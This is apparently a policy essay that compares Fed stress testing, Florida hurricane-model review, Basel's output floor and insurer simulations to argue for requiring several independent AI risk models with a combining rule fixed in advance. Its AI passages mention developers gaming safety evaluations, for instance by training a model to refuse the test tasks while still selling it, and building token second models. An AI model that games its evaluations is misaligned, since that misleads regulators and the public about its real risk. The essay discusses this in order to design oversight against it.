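Barr also expected banks to game the published models. They could move into risky assets whose losses the models underestimate, make their balance sheets look safer just before the test, or buy temporary protection against losses that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. He thought they would invest less in their own risk management and crowd into the same favoured assets. Publication is hard to reverse, and Barr objected that the Fed had released the details before asking whether it should.

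The two sides disagreed about how much gaming to expect. An official quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said that supervisors would closely monitor changes in banks' portfolios and make sure that banks held enough capital for their risks. Gaming can also be expensive for a bank, which may have to give up profitable lending to improve its result. Neither side had much evidence for its view, because the Fed's proposal, according to Barr, acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

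Barr did have a figure for another part of the package, the Fed's revisions to several models when it published them. If the Fed had used the new models of credit, market and operational losses in the 2024 or 2025 test, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected changes to its bank income model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The $115 billion measures the effect of changing the models, so it is not evidence that publishing them leads to gaming.

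His prediction that the process would slow the test down has some early support. In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing capital requirements in place while it considered the comments, instead of updating them with that year's results. Barr dissented, calling the existing levels outdated (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). But a delay during the changeover doesn't prove that the test will stagnate.

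### Too much reliance on one set of models

Some critics think the Fed relies too heavily on its own models, and that this is a larger problem than whether it publishes them. Schuermann argued that the Fed should also use the banks' internal projections, according to the Risk.net article *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that the tests suppress diversity in risk management and expose the whole financial system to the weaknesses of the Fed's models. It proposes banning regulators from modelling risk and requiring banks to meet a simple capital ratio instead. Every bank would still share a single method, though a cruder one than the Fed's.

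Using the banks' projections would bring back some disagreement, which could help guard against a shared mistake, but it could also lead to gaming because banks benefit from optimistic projections. Several commenters on the 2019 policy statement wanted the Fed to rely more on banks' models, while another said that the failure of those models in the financial crisis showed why banks needed an independent check. The new income model already relies partly on figures from the banking industry, and Barr expects this to encourage more optimistic estimates.

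Fewer banks now have to produce their own estimates. Every bank with more than $10 billion in assets once had to run its own test. Since reforms in 2019, only the eight that regulators class as systemically important worldwide must do so every year, while some others do so every two years and most are exempt, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a Risk.net commentary. The commentary also cites a 2011 comparison by Bill Dudley, then president of the New York Fed. He suggested that if the Fed ran only its own tests and told banks exactly how to do them, it would be like a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never learns whether the child can manage alone.

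### Did the tests make banks more alike?

Gaming can give banks a shared weakness even if each bank acts alone. Suppose ten banks each have $1 billion in loans, half to hotels and half to farms. In the Fed's imaginary recession, hotel loans would lose 8% of their value and farm loans would lose 2%. The Fed's scenario leaves out drought, which would cause farm loans to lose 8% but wouldn't affect hotels.

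Each bank can improve its test result by lending only to farms. If all ten do so, their combined losses fall from $500 million to $200 million in the test but rise from $400 million to $800 million in a drought.

*United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2023) models this process mathematically. A bank that manages risk for its own reasons considers everything that could go wrong with a loan, but a bank under a stress test cares mostly about the risks in the scenario. In the model, banks become more alike when the tested risk makes up enough of the total risk and when the test is hard to pass. They do not always converge, because each is better at some kinds of lending than others.

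To see whether this had happened, Gandhi and Purnanandam compared 50 US banks that had more than $10 billion in assets, and so faced regular stress tests from 2013, with 172 smaller banks that did not. They measured how closely the banks' daily share prices moved together after removing market-wide movements. A correlation of 0 means two banks' prices moved independently, and 1 means they moved in step. The average for pairs of banks rose from about 0.13 in 2013 to about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Other financial companies, such as insurers, showed no similar rise.

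Stress tests probably account for only part of that increase. The correlation among tested banks rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more than among untested banks. But more than three-quarters of the banks in the sample were untested. The overall average could hardly have tripled unless their prices had also begun to move together, so something other than the tests must have affected both groups.

The rest of the evidence still suggests that the tests had some effect. Tested banks came to respond more similarly to five of six economic variables of the kind used in the scenarios, including house prices and mortgage rates. Their assets and sources of income also became more alike. After failing a test, banks became more similar to the other tested banks, although failure also brings closer supervision, which could have had the same effect. Tested banks also became more exposed to a risk that Gandhi and Purnanandam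 constructed to be unrelated to the test variables. This matches the pattern in the farm example and is the most worrying of their results.

The whole rise happened before the Fed published its models in full, so withholding the details did not prevent banks from converging. The rise also appeared among the smaller tested banks, which ran their own tests under scenarios set by regulators. Shared scenarios may therefore be enough to align what companies do, even if their models differ. But share prices reflect what banks own and how they earn money, not how they estimate risk. So the study supports Barr's fear that banks would crowd into the same assets more than it supports Bernanke's fear that they would all adopt the same model.

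### What carries over to AI

Shared scenarios would probably have the same effect on AI developers. If every developer had to model ransom attacks on mid-sized companies, each would have a reason to concentrate its safeguards on those attacks and neglect a kind that the method leaves out. The comment process would have a similar bias, because developers know most about the method's mistakes and have little reason to report those that make their models look safe.

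Gaming could be easier in AI than in banking. A bank often has to change what it owns to get a better stress test result, which makes it lose business. A developer may be able to train its model to refuse the test tasks and still sell it to the same customers. The Fed also tests banks with its own models, whereas AI developers currently produce their own risk estimates.

A procedure like the Fed's would also be too slow for AI. Under its 2019 policy, when a new model would change any bank's capital ratio by half a percentage point or more, the Fed averaged the old and new models' results for a year before switching fully. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, could no longer distinguish the best AI models after about a year, so a method that averaged in the previous year's test would have relied partly on an outdated one.

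The biggest difference is how much experience there is to check the estimates against. Some borrowers default every year, and the Fed updates its models annually with new data. Severe recessions are rare, so the Fed can seldom check its worst-case estimates, but ordinary losses can reveal some mistakes. Cybercrime records might do the same for the ransom example, if investigators could tell which attacks involved AI. There are no past cases of a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills millions.

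Suppose a shared method puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the method, because there would be about a 90% chance of ten such years even at the higher risk. A second method that gave 1 in 100 would show much sooner that one of the estimates might be wrong. It would not show which figure was right, and with no losses to check them against, someone would have to compare the assumptions behind them.

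## The case for a common report with several required models

A regulator could take a middle position between one shared method and a free choice of methods by standardising the report but not the whole calculation. It would fix the format, the definitions and some of the scenarios, and require every developer to run at least two risk models built on different assumptions. All developers would then count the same things as damage, over the same period and for the same kinds of attack. They could still disagree about how much an AI model helps criminals, provided they showed estimates from more than one method.

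The second model, a *required alternative model*, is there mainly to expose mistakes. When the shared test gave AI models too little time, every developer reported $20 million of ransom damage instead of $60 million. If each developer had also made an estimate from a trial in which volunteers used the AI model to attack a practice network, the same report might have contained both figures, and someone would have had to explain the gap. The requirement also makes gaming harder, because training an AI model to refuse the tasks in a test does little to lower the second estimate if the volunteers can reword their requests.

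### Why the workshop favoured several models

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report an "emerging consensus" that the field will need several risk models rather than a single unified one, partly because regulators have different questions to answer. Regulators need a risk model whose estimate is clearly above or below a limit to decide whether an AI model has crossed it, and one that traces how each safeguard would interrupt an attack to decide which safeguards to require. A risk model built for one of these purposes may give distorted answers when used for the other.

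Using several models also helps people judge uncertainty. They can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions produce similar estimates, and when the estimates diverge, the gap helps identify which assumptions matter most. Models can also produce the same priorities even when their estimates of the level of risk differ. One might estimate that vetting customers prevents $40 million of damage a year and that training the AI model to refuse prevents $10 million, while another puts the figures at $4 million and $1 million. Vetting comes first in both, but as with the ammonia store and the banks, agreement on the order does not settle whether an estimate is under a limit.

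Jackson and colleagues cite climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting, where researchers combine models using Bayesian model averaging. This method gives more weight to models with more predictive skill. Weather forecasters find out every day which of their models did well, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the weights would have to come from judgment.

The workshop is fairly weak evidence of what experts think. The paper does not give the number of participants who agreed, and its authors include the lead developers of both designs it compares. Each design would have a place in a system with several models. The paper recommends an "ensemble approach" only in general terms and does not propose that the law require every developer to run two models.

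### Scenario chains and Bayesian networks

The two designs differ mainly in how they treat the links between stages. A scenario chain, which Murray and colleagues use, multiplies together the chances of success at each stage. In the ransom example, this gave an overall chance of 1.5%.

A Bayesian network, which maps how some events make others more likely, can include the victim's defences and causes that affect several stages. For example, experts may not know whether an AI model's skill on tests carries over to real company networks. The table shows the results if they gave each possibility a 50% chance.

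| | Get in | Run unnoticed | Spread | Extort | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill carries over | 60% | 60% | 30% | 75% | 8.1% |
| Skill does not carry over | 20% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 0.075% |
| Average | 40% | 37.5% | 20% | 50% | 4.1% |

Each stage has the same average as in the chain, but the overall chance of success is 4.1% instead of 1.5%, and expected harm is about $164 million a year instead of $60 million. The figures are higher because the stages tend to succeed or fail together, which multiplying their averages doesn't account for.

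A chain can give the right answer too, if the experts are careful. Attackers who reach the last stage are probably using a model whose skill carries over, so an expert should put their chance of success there at about 74% rather than 50%. But Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent. They consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

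Networks get harder to build as they grow. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten quantities form 45. For a yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes, experts must supply eight probabilities. With ten causes they must supply 1,024, most of which would be guesses. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't represent a cycle in which defenders fix a weakness, attackers switch to another, and defenders respond again. Chains usually describe a single moment too, but they are easier to follow and show which stage holds attackers back.

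The designs would make a reasonable pair. If the chain gives 1.5% and the network gives 4.1%, reviewers know to ask whether the stages share a cause. But if both models use inputs from the same tests and experts, an error in those inputs will affect both.

### Why the combining rule has to come first

Several estimates still have to lead to one decision. For example, three risk models might put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.4%, 1.5% and 6%, when the tolerance is 2%.

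| Combining rule | Result | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.5% | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures multiplied together) | 1.5% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.6% | No |
| Maximum | 6% | No |

There is a reasonable argument for each rule. The median is not affected by one wild estimate, but for the same reason it would stay at 1.5% even if the highest estimate rose to 60%. The geometric mean treats an estimate four times too high and one four times too low as equally wrong, which suits quantities that experts know only roughly. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one model is right and each is equally likely to be that one. A one-in-three chance that the risk is 6% then adds two percentage points by itself. The maximum is the most cautious rule, but its result can depend entirely on the worst model.

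People who choose the combining rule after seeing the figures are therefore choosing the verdict. The developer can argue for the median and a critic for the arithmetic mean, both without saying anything false. Method shopping would continue, with people picking the combining rule that suits them instead of the model.

The list of models has to be fixed in advance too. Under the arithmetic mean, a developer could add two models that each give 0.5% and lower the result from 2.6% to 1.8%. Under the maximum, an extra model can never lower the result, so the developer would run as few as the rules allowed. With only two models, the median and the arithmetic mean are the same.

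The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which insures coastal property against storms, has considered a compromise between the median and the mean of several models' results. According to Insurance Business' *TWIA panel recommends four models for 2026 hurricane loss estimates*, a committee proposed using four commercial models to estimate the association's one-in-fifty-year loss. The highest and lowest results would count for 20% each and the middle two for 30% each. If the models gave $4 billion, $5 billion, $6 billion and $11 billion, the combined estimate would be $6.3 billion, between the median of $5.5 billion and the mean of $6.5 billion. Because the weights depend on rank, nobody can use them to favour a particular company's model.

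Jackson and colleagues do not settle on a rule for combining the models' estimates, but they suggest that it should depend on the purpose. Enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while a rougher or lower estimate may be enough for ranking safeguards. This is a reason not to use the median for catastrophes. They also warn that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some scenarios. If all three models leave out the same kind of attack, even the highest estimate may be too low.

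### Sending wide disagreement to review

Any average of the three estimates hides the fifteenfold gap between the highest and the lowest. A rule could instead require a review whenever the models' estimates fall on opposite sides of the tolerance, or whenever the highest is more than ten times the lowest. Reviewers would look for the assumptions behind the gap and decide by a set date. Until then the highest estimate would apply, so the developer would gain nothing by prolonging the review.

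Perhaps the 1.5% model assumes that one group a year attempts the catastrophe, with a 1.5% chance of success, while the 6% model assumes four groups, each with the same chance. The 0.4% model assumes one group with a 0.4% chance. Reviewers can then look for evidence about the number of groups, which may settle the decision whichever average is used. If they settle on one group, the three models give 0.4%, 1.5% and 1.5%, and the release passes under every rule in the table. If they settle on three, the models give 1.2%, 4.4% and 4.4%, and it fails under every rule.

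Real disagreements will often be messier, and without good evidence about the number of groups, the reviewers will need a default rule after all. The trigger is also hard to set. Anterola and colleagues found a sevenfold gap between two estimates of a single success rate, so a threefold trigger might send almost every release to review. A tenfold trigger would still catch some harmless gaps, such as one between 0.001% and 0.02%, when both are far below the tolerance. A more useful test is probably whether the models fall on opposite sides of the tolerance, because that is when the disagreement could change the decision.

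### The output floor in banking

Bank regulators already use a second calculation to limit what a bank can gain from its own model. Under the international Basel III rules, the *output floor* keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 10%, it then needs $7.25 billion of capital instead of $6 billion. The floor has no effect if the bank's model gives $72.5 billion or more.

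The Basel III output floor combines the two estimates by a rule fixed in advance, taking the bank's own figure or 72.5% of the standard one, whichever is higher. Banks can still use their own models, but the rule does little to find mistakes because nobody has to explain why the two methods differ. It also applies only to the total, so a very low estimate for mortgages can go unnoticed if the estimates for other loans are high. When the floor binds, the standard method determines the bank's capital requirement, so any mistake in that method affects the requirement too. The Risk.net article *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported an older projection that the floor would bind for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

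A floor of 72.5% would be much stricter for AI, where two reasonable estimates can differ tenfold. It would often override the lower estimate, and developers would then report 72.5% of the standard result. A floor at a tenth of the standard result would leave more room for disagreement but give less protection against optimistic models.

By the end of September 2025, the output floor was in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2025). Britain published its final Basel III rules in January 2026 and plans to apply most of them from 1 January 2027, with the floor phased in (Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3*, 2026). US regulators, by contrast, have rejected the floor (Wilkes, *Europe's next chore*, 2026). They proposed new capital rules on 19 March 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*), but the proposal has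 no deadline for putting them into effect (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

The American decision has put pressure on the European Union, which is phasing in its floor. The full floor would raise EU banks' risk charges by an average of 8% by 2033, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce that increase more than any other reform under discussion. France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026).

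*Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 1 December 2026) reports the argument that the output floor should be reformed because reviews and repairs of banks' own models have already dealt with the variation in risk-weighted assets. AI developers could make the same argument against a required alternative model once they had fixed the known faults in their first one. But the alternative model is also meant to catch faults that nobody has found yet.

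### Florida's hurricane models

Florida comes closer to the middle position, because it accepts competing models and makes their owners report in a common form. Home insurers there use computer models to estimate hurricane losses and justify their premiums. Insurers usually have the opposite incentive from AI developers, since a higher estimate supports a higher price. In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models are acceptable. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, its twelve members include a consumer advocate, an insurance company actuary, and academic experts in statistics, meteorology and structural engineering.

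The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out how the commission reviews a model. The modelling company submits evidence that its model meets standards in six groups, ranging from meteorology to software, and fills in standard forms, including one for expected losses by ZIP code. A team of specialists then inspects the model at the company's premises, where it can see trade secrets. The commission questions the company, partly in a closed meeting, and votes in public on each group of standards. The model must meet all the standards. The commission's principles require it to weigh the costs of its reviews and not to restrict competition or innovation.

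Florida insurers must use an accepted model and may not adjust it. Before a 2023 law, each had to choose a single model, which some in the industry complained could skew their rate requests, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Experts told the publication that the models' projected losses often differed by as much as 50%. Insurers may now average two or more models. If they do, the Florida Legislature's *627.062 Rate standards* (2025) requires them to use the same average throughout the state, so they cannot use one combination on the coast and another inland to get the higher figure in each place. They must also justify any unequal weights.

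Averaging is optional, though, so an insurer can still pick whichever accepted model suits it best. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, so two accepted models can both be "accurate" and still disagree by 50%. The standards do include a comparison with losses from past hurricanes, but there is no equivalent comparison for AI catastrophes.

In August 2026 the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026) listed models from six organisations, including a public model from Florida International University. Acceptance for all six runs until 1 November 2027. The list also shows that the commission can handle small updates quickly. It accepted one version of Moody's hurricane model thirteen times in fourteen months as the software used to run it changed.

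Full reviews take much longer. The commission adopted its latest standards in October 2025 but scheduled inspections for January to April 2027 and votes for May to July. An AI test chosen in October 2025 could be obsolete by then. The commission was also short of experts in November 2025, when five of its twelve seats were vacant, including those for meteorology, statistics and computer systems.

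### Cost, token models and official discretion

One objection to requiring two risk models is that even one takes a lot of experts' time, and participants in the AI workshop worried that the field has too few resources to keep up with new threats. Developers could save money by using the same scenario definitions and attack steps in both models. Cybersecurity already has a widely used catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, although nothing comparable exists for biological weapons or loss of control over AI. But comparing the models can't reveal a mistake in a part they share. A rough second model built from different evidence may therefore be worth more than a detailed one that reuses most of the first.

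Developers could also comply without learning anything. A company could redraw its four-stage chain as a network, copy the numbers across and report 1.5% twice, which would look like confirmation. The review rule encourages this, because a company whose models agree can avoid a review. The requirement would have to specify how the models must differ. For instance, one could rely on test scores and the other on incident records or trials with volunteers. Developers could also submit the second model's assumptions before running it, which would make it harder to adjust them until the answers matched.

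A stronger remedy is to have someone other than the developer build the second model. Some workshop participants thought that developers should produce the basic risk models and that outside evaluators should challenge or extend them with independent information. Participants also raised the need to stop organisations from auditing developers they provide services to. A cheaper variant, based on Florida's public hurricane model, is for a university to maintain one alternative model for all developers. Any mistake in that model would then affect every developer, but a gap between its result and a developer's own could still reveal the mistake.

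Officials may also choose the number they like. A regulator under pressure to approve a release can prefer the median as easily as the developer can. In Texas, the state insurance commissioner could approve the windstorm association's approach or select an alternative. Jackson and colleagues discuss an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from independently built climate models. They warn that the climate panel's need for consensus has left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and they expect similar pressure over AI.

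Fixing the combining rule in advance helps, but officials who can roughly predict the models' results can still choose a lenient rule. The law could therefore let them apply a stricter result than the rule gives, but not a looser one, much as the output floor can only raise a bank's total. Officials would sometimes hold back an AI model that was safe enough to release, so developers would need a way to appeal.

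## When a shared error does more harm than scattered errors

A second risk model, or a second developer's method, helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. How much it helps depends on the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Simple mathematics shows how much five estimates are worth compared with one, and whether five developers do better with their own methods or with a single, more accurate one. Neither arrangement is always safer, because some disasters happen if just one developer is badly wrong, and others only if all of them are.

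### How much five estimates are worth

Suppose N analysts estimate the same quantity. They have no overall tendency to guess high or low, each analyst's error has variance s² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two analysts have correlation r. The sum of the N errors has a variance of Ns² from the individual errors, plus N(N − 1)rs² because they move together. The mean is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by N², which comes to

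s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

Adding analysts shrinks the second term but not the first. We can think of r as the share of the variance that comes from something all the analysts share, such as the same incident records. Averaging tends to cancel their individual errors, but it can't correct errors in records they all rely on.

If the errors were independent, the variance of the mean would be s²/N. Comparing the two expressions gives the *effective number* of estimates, meaning the number of independent estimates that would be as accurate as the N correlated ones:

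N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

At a correlation of 0.2, five estimates are worth 5/1.8, or about 2.8 independent ones. At 0.9, they are worth 5/4.6, or about 1.1. Recruiting more analysts doesn't solve this, because the effective number of independent estimates can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, estimates from a thousand analysts are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) derives the variance formula in another form and fits it to professional forecasts of the US economy from 1968 to 2023. The correlations between forecasters were about 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation, and most of the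 benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasters. The paper also proves that the formula still describes the average group of a given size when some pairs of forecasters are more alike than others.

Ignoring the correlation between estimates makes people overconfident. Magnus and Vasnev (2023) warn in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* that it can make the range around a combined forecast much too narrow. If five estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, someone who assumes they are independent will report a range less than half as wide as it should be.

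The formula also shows how little a token alternative model adds. If a developer copies the numbers from its first model into the second, their errors have a correlation of 1 and the two models count as one estimate. Two equally accurate models count as 1.05 independent estimates if the correlation is 0.9, and as about 1.7 if it is 0.2.

### Five developers with one method or five

Suppose five developers each have a model that would cause $60 million of ransom damage a year, and the limit is $20 million. A developer that understates the risk by a factor of three or more will report $20 million or less and release its model.

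Estimates like these tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, so this example measures errors on a log10 scale, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the truth. Separate methods give independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.0, which puts about two-thirds of estimates within a factor of ten of the true figure. Two developers' estimates would then differ more than ninefold about half the time. The shared method is more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so its estimate is within a factor of four of the true figure about two-thirds of the time. However, all five developers get the same error from it. Both standard deviations are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

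On this scale, a threefold understatement is an error of −0.477. For a separate method, that is 0.477 standard deviations below the truth, and 32% of estimates fall at least that low. For the shared method, it is 0.477/0.6, or about 0.8 standard deviations, and 21% of estimates do. The chance that all five separate methods understate the risk at least threefold is 0.317⁵, or 0.3%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.683⁵, or 85%.

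| Who understates the risk at least threefold | Separate methods | Shared method |
|---|---|---|
| A given developer | 32% | 21% |
| At least one of the five | 85% | 21% |
| Three or more | 19% | 21% |
| All five | 0.3% | 21% |

The shared method is much better where one developer's badly wrong estimate is enough for a disaster. If a single model could help terrorists make a pandemic virus, releasing it could lead to an attack even if the four other companies had estimated the risk correctly and held their models back. But if safety depends on at least one developer noticing a danger, separate methods are much better. Suppose all five models make a new kind of ransom attack possible, and companies could block it if anyone warned them in time. At least one developer is almost certain to avoid a threefold understatement of the risk if they use separate methods, whereas there is a 21% chance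 that none will if they share one.

Most dangers combine the two. Suppose society suffers one loss if any developer wrongly releases its model, and a further loss if all five do, because then nobody has given a warning. With these figures, separate methods are better only if the further loss is more than about three times the first.

A dangerous model is also harder to notice than the 0.3% suggests. The highest of five independent estimates would typically be about 200 times the lowest, so a regulator would see conflicting numbers rather than one clear warning. Harmless models would also set off alarms. If the true figure were $2 million, a tenth of the limit, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of five developers estimated $20 million or more, compared with 5% under the shared method. A regulator who gets false alarms about most of the harmless models may well ignore a real one.

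### How accurate the shared method has to be

The standard deviation of 0.6 was a guess, so it is worth asking how far it could change before the ranking did.

For a given developer, the shared method is better if its standard deviation is below 1.0, meaning it is more accurate than a separate method. To reduce the chance that three or more developers are wrong, its standard deviation must be below about 0.53, which is somewhat lower than assumed.

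If the aim is to prevent even one bad mistake, the shared method's accuracy hardly matters. However inaccurate it is, a shared method that is equally likely to be too high or too low will understate the risk by a factor of three or more less than half the time, while the separate methods produce at least one such mistake 85% of the time. A shared method with a standard deviation of 0.6 would reach 85% only if it were strongly biased, with estimates typically about 13 times too low.

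The opposite is true if the aim is to prevent everyone from being wrong together. The shared method's standard deviation would then have to fall to about 0.17, which means coming within a factor of 1.5 of the truth two-thirds of the time. Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of a single success rate differed sevenfold, so nobody is close to that accuracy for AI.

These comparisons assume that the separate methods' errors are independent, which favours those methods. In the next table, the errors still have a standard deviation of 1.0, and only the correlation between them changes.

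| Correlation between the separate methods | At least one developer understates threefold | All five do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 19% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between the separate methods' errors makes it more than five times as likely that all five developers understate the risk together. At 0.9, the separate methods lose nearly all their advantage. All five developers then understate the risk 19% of the time, compared with 21% under the shared method. Each developer is also still less accurate than it would be with the shared method.

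So far each developer has relied on its own estimate. If all five assessed the same AI model, a regulator could combine their results by taking the geometric mean, since the errors are multiplicative. With independent errors, the combined estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.45 and would understate the risk at least threefold only 14% of the time, making it more accurate than the shared method. At a correlation of 0.2, its variance would be 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, giving a standard deviation of 0.6 and the same accuracy as the shared method. At any higher correlation the shared method is more accurate, and it doesn't require giving five teams access to the same model.

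### The most optimistic developer

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to illustrate a general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and the step is a bad idea, those who judge it correctly do nothing, but the person who overrates it most goes ahead. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

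The curse can arise even when no one is selfish or biased. If each person has a chance p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N people makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This formula also gives the 85% in the developer example. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each person has a 16% chance of error. With four people able to act, the chance that at least one errs is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

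As a group grows, the average of its estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but its most optimistic estimate tends to get further away. With separate methods, the lowest of the five developers' estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the truth, or about 15 times too low (10 to the power 1.16). The most optimistic developer would typically report about $4 million instead of $60 million. With ten developers, the lowest estimate would typically be about 35 times too low. Correlation reduces this error, so with a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of five estimates would be about seven times too low.

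Careful methods do not remove the problem either. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the chance of a mistaken step grows with the number of people even when each leans towards pessimism. If the five developers' separate methods typically overstate the risk threefold, there is still a 61% chance that at least one developer reports $20 million or less.

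One remedy is to allow for the curse in advance. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, and a developer could likewise multiply its estimate by a safety factor. To bring the chance of at least one wrongful release down from 85% to the shared method's 21%, all five developers would have to multiply their estimates by about 16. But each developer would then have a 58% chance of holding back a model with a true figure of $2 million, compared with 16% without the safety factor.

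Bostrom and colleagues also consider a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person decides for everyone. It lifts the unilateralist's curse because the decision no longer goes to whoever is most optimistic. A shared method works similarly, since all five developers rely on one estimate. But Bostrom and colleagues note that the rule offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment, and a shared method likewise offers no protection against a common-mode error.

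They also discuss a majority vote, which in effect uses the median estimate. It does well in their simplified model, but they do not commit to it. In the developer example, a majority vote would wrongly approve the models 19% of the time, slightly less often than the shared method would. But all five developers would have to assess the same model, and the optimistic ones would have to accept the result.

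The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block a step, so good steps are blocked too often. If a regulator used the highest estimate from three risk models whose errors were independent, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, that estimate would typically be about seven times too high. Using the highest estimate may be acceptable for preventing a catastrophe, but it is a poor way to estimate ordinary losses.

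Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that one actor taking the step is enough to cause the full harm, whoever that actor is. This assumption fits the release of an AI model that would let terrorists make a virus. It fits ransom attacks less well, because each extra release can add to the damage. For ransom attacks, the expected number of wrongful releases is a more useful measure. It is about 1.6 out of five with separate methods and 1.1 with the shared one, a much smaller difference than that between the 85% and 21% chances of at least one wrongful release.

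The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if people had always conformed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it, but they add that people may remember such successes better than the failures. In AI, a rule could also stop an optimistic developer from releasing a model on its own judgment while leaving a pessimistic one free to publish a higher risk estimate.

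### Insurers with one risk model or four

An insurer's failure can damage other firms, whereas in the developer example one company's mistake does not make another's more harmful. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) simulates what happens when many insurers rely on the same risk model.

They argue that Solvency II, the EU rules that require insurers to use certified models, is so strict that it helped drive insurers to buy their models from a few vendors. In surveys of insurers in Bermuda, the share using only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share using three fell from 21% to zero. Bermuda is outside the EU, so the surveys show that the variety of models was shrinking but not that Solvency II was the cause.

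The simulated world has four regions, and a catastrophe hits each about once every 33 years. Insurers, and the reinsurers that insure them, use a risk model to decide how many policies their capital can support. Heinrich and colleagues designed four risk models to be equally inaccurate. Each model understates the risk in a different region and overstates it in the other three. In one setting, every firm uses the same model. In the others, the firms are split evenly between two, three or four models. Heinrich and colleagues ran each setting 400 times, with the same catastrophes in the same months, so that any consistent difference would come from the number of models.

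The published version of *A simulation of the insurance industry* gives the number of events in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt:

| Version of the simulation | One risk model | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,212 | 3,013 | 1,981 | 1,561 |
| No reinsurers | 4,385 | 2,453 | 1,686 | 1,229 |
| Half the safety margin | 22,486 | 16,137 | 12,419 | 10,323 |

In the standard version, using four models instead of one reduced these large failures by 63%, although the total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed. When every firm understates the risk in the same region, they all hold too little capital for a catastrophe there. With four models, only about a quarter of the firms are unprepared for the same catastrophe. The simulated industry also had 21% more insurers and 55% more spare capital with four models, and it left half as many risks uninsured.

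The safety margin made a bigger difference than the number of models. In the standard version, firms tried to hold twice the capital required under their risk model. In the last row of the table, they held only the required amount, and large failures were far more common even with four models (10,323) than with one model and the full margin (4,212). A regulator using a shared method could therefore offset some of the danger by requiring a larger buffer.

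INET Oxford's *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models*, a press release about the study, calls on regulators to encourage a wider set of approved models. The simulation gives this less support than it seems to, because Heinrich and colleagues chose four risk models, no two of which understated the risk in the same region. If all four had done so, using more of them would not have helped. The researchers also say their results come from "an entirely hypothetical world" that they had not fitted to real insurance market data.

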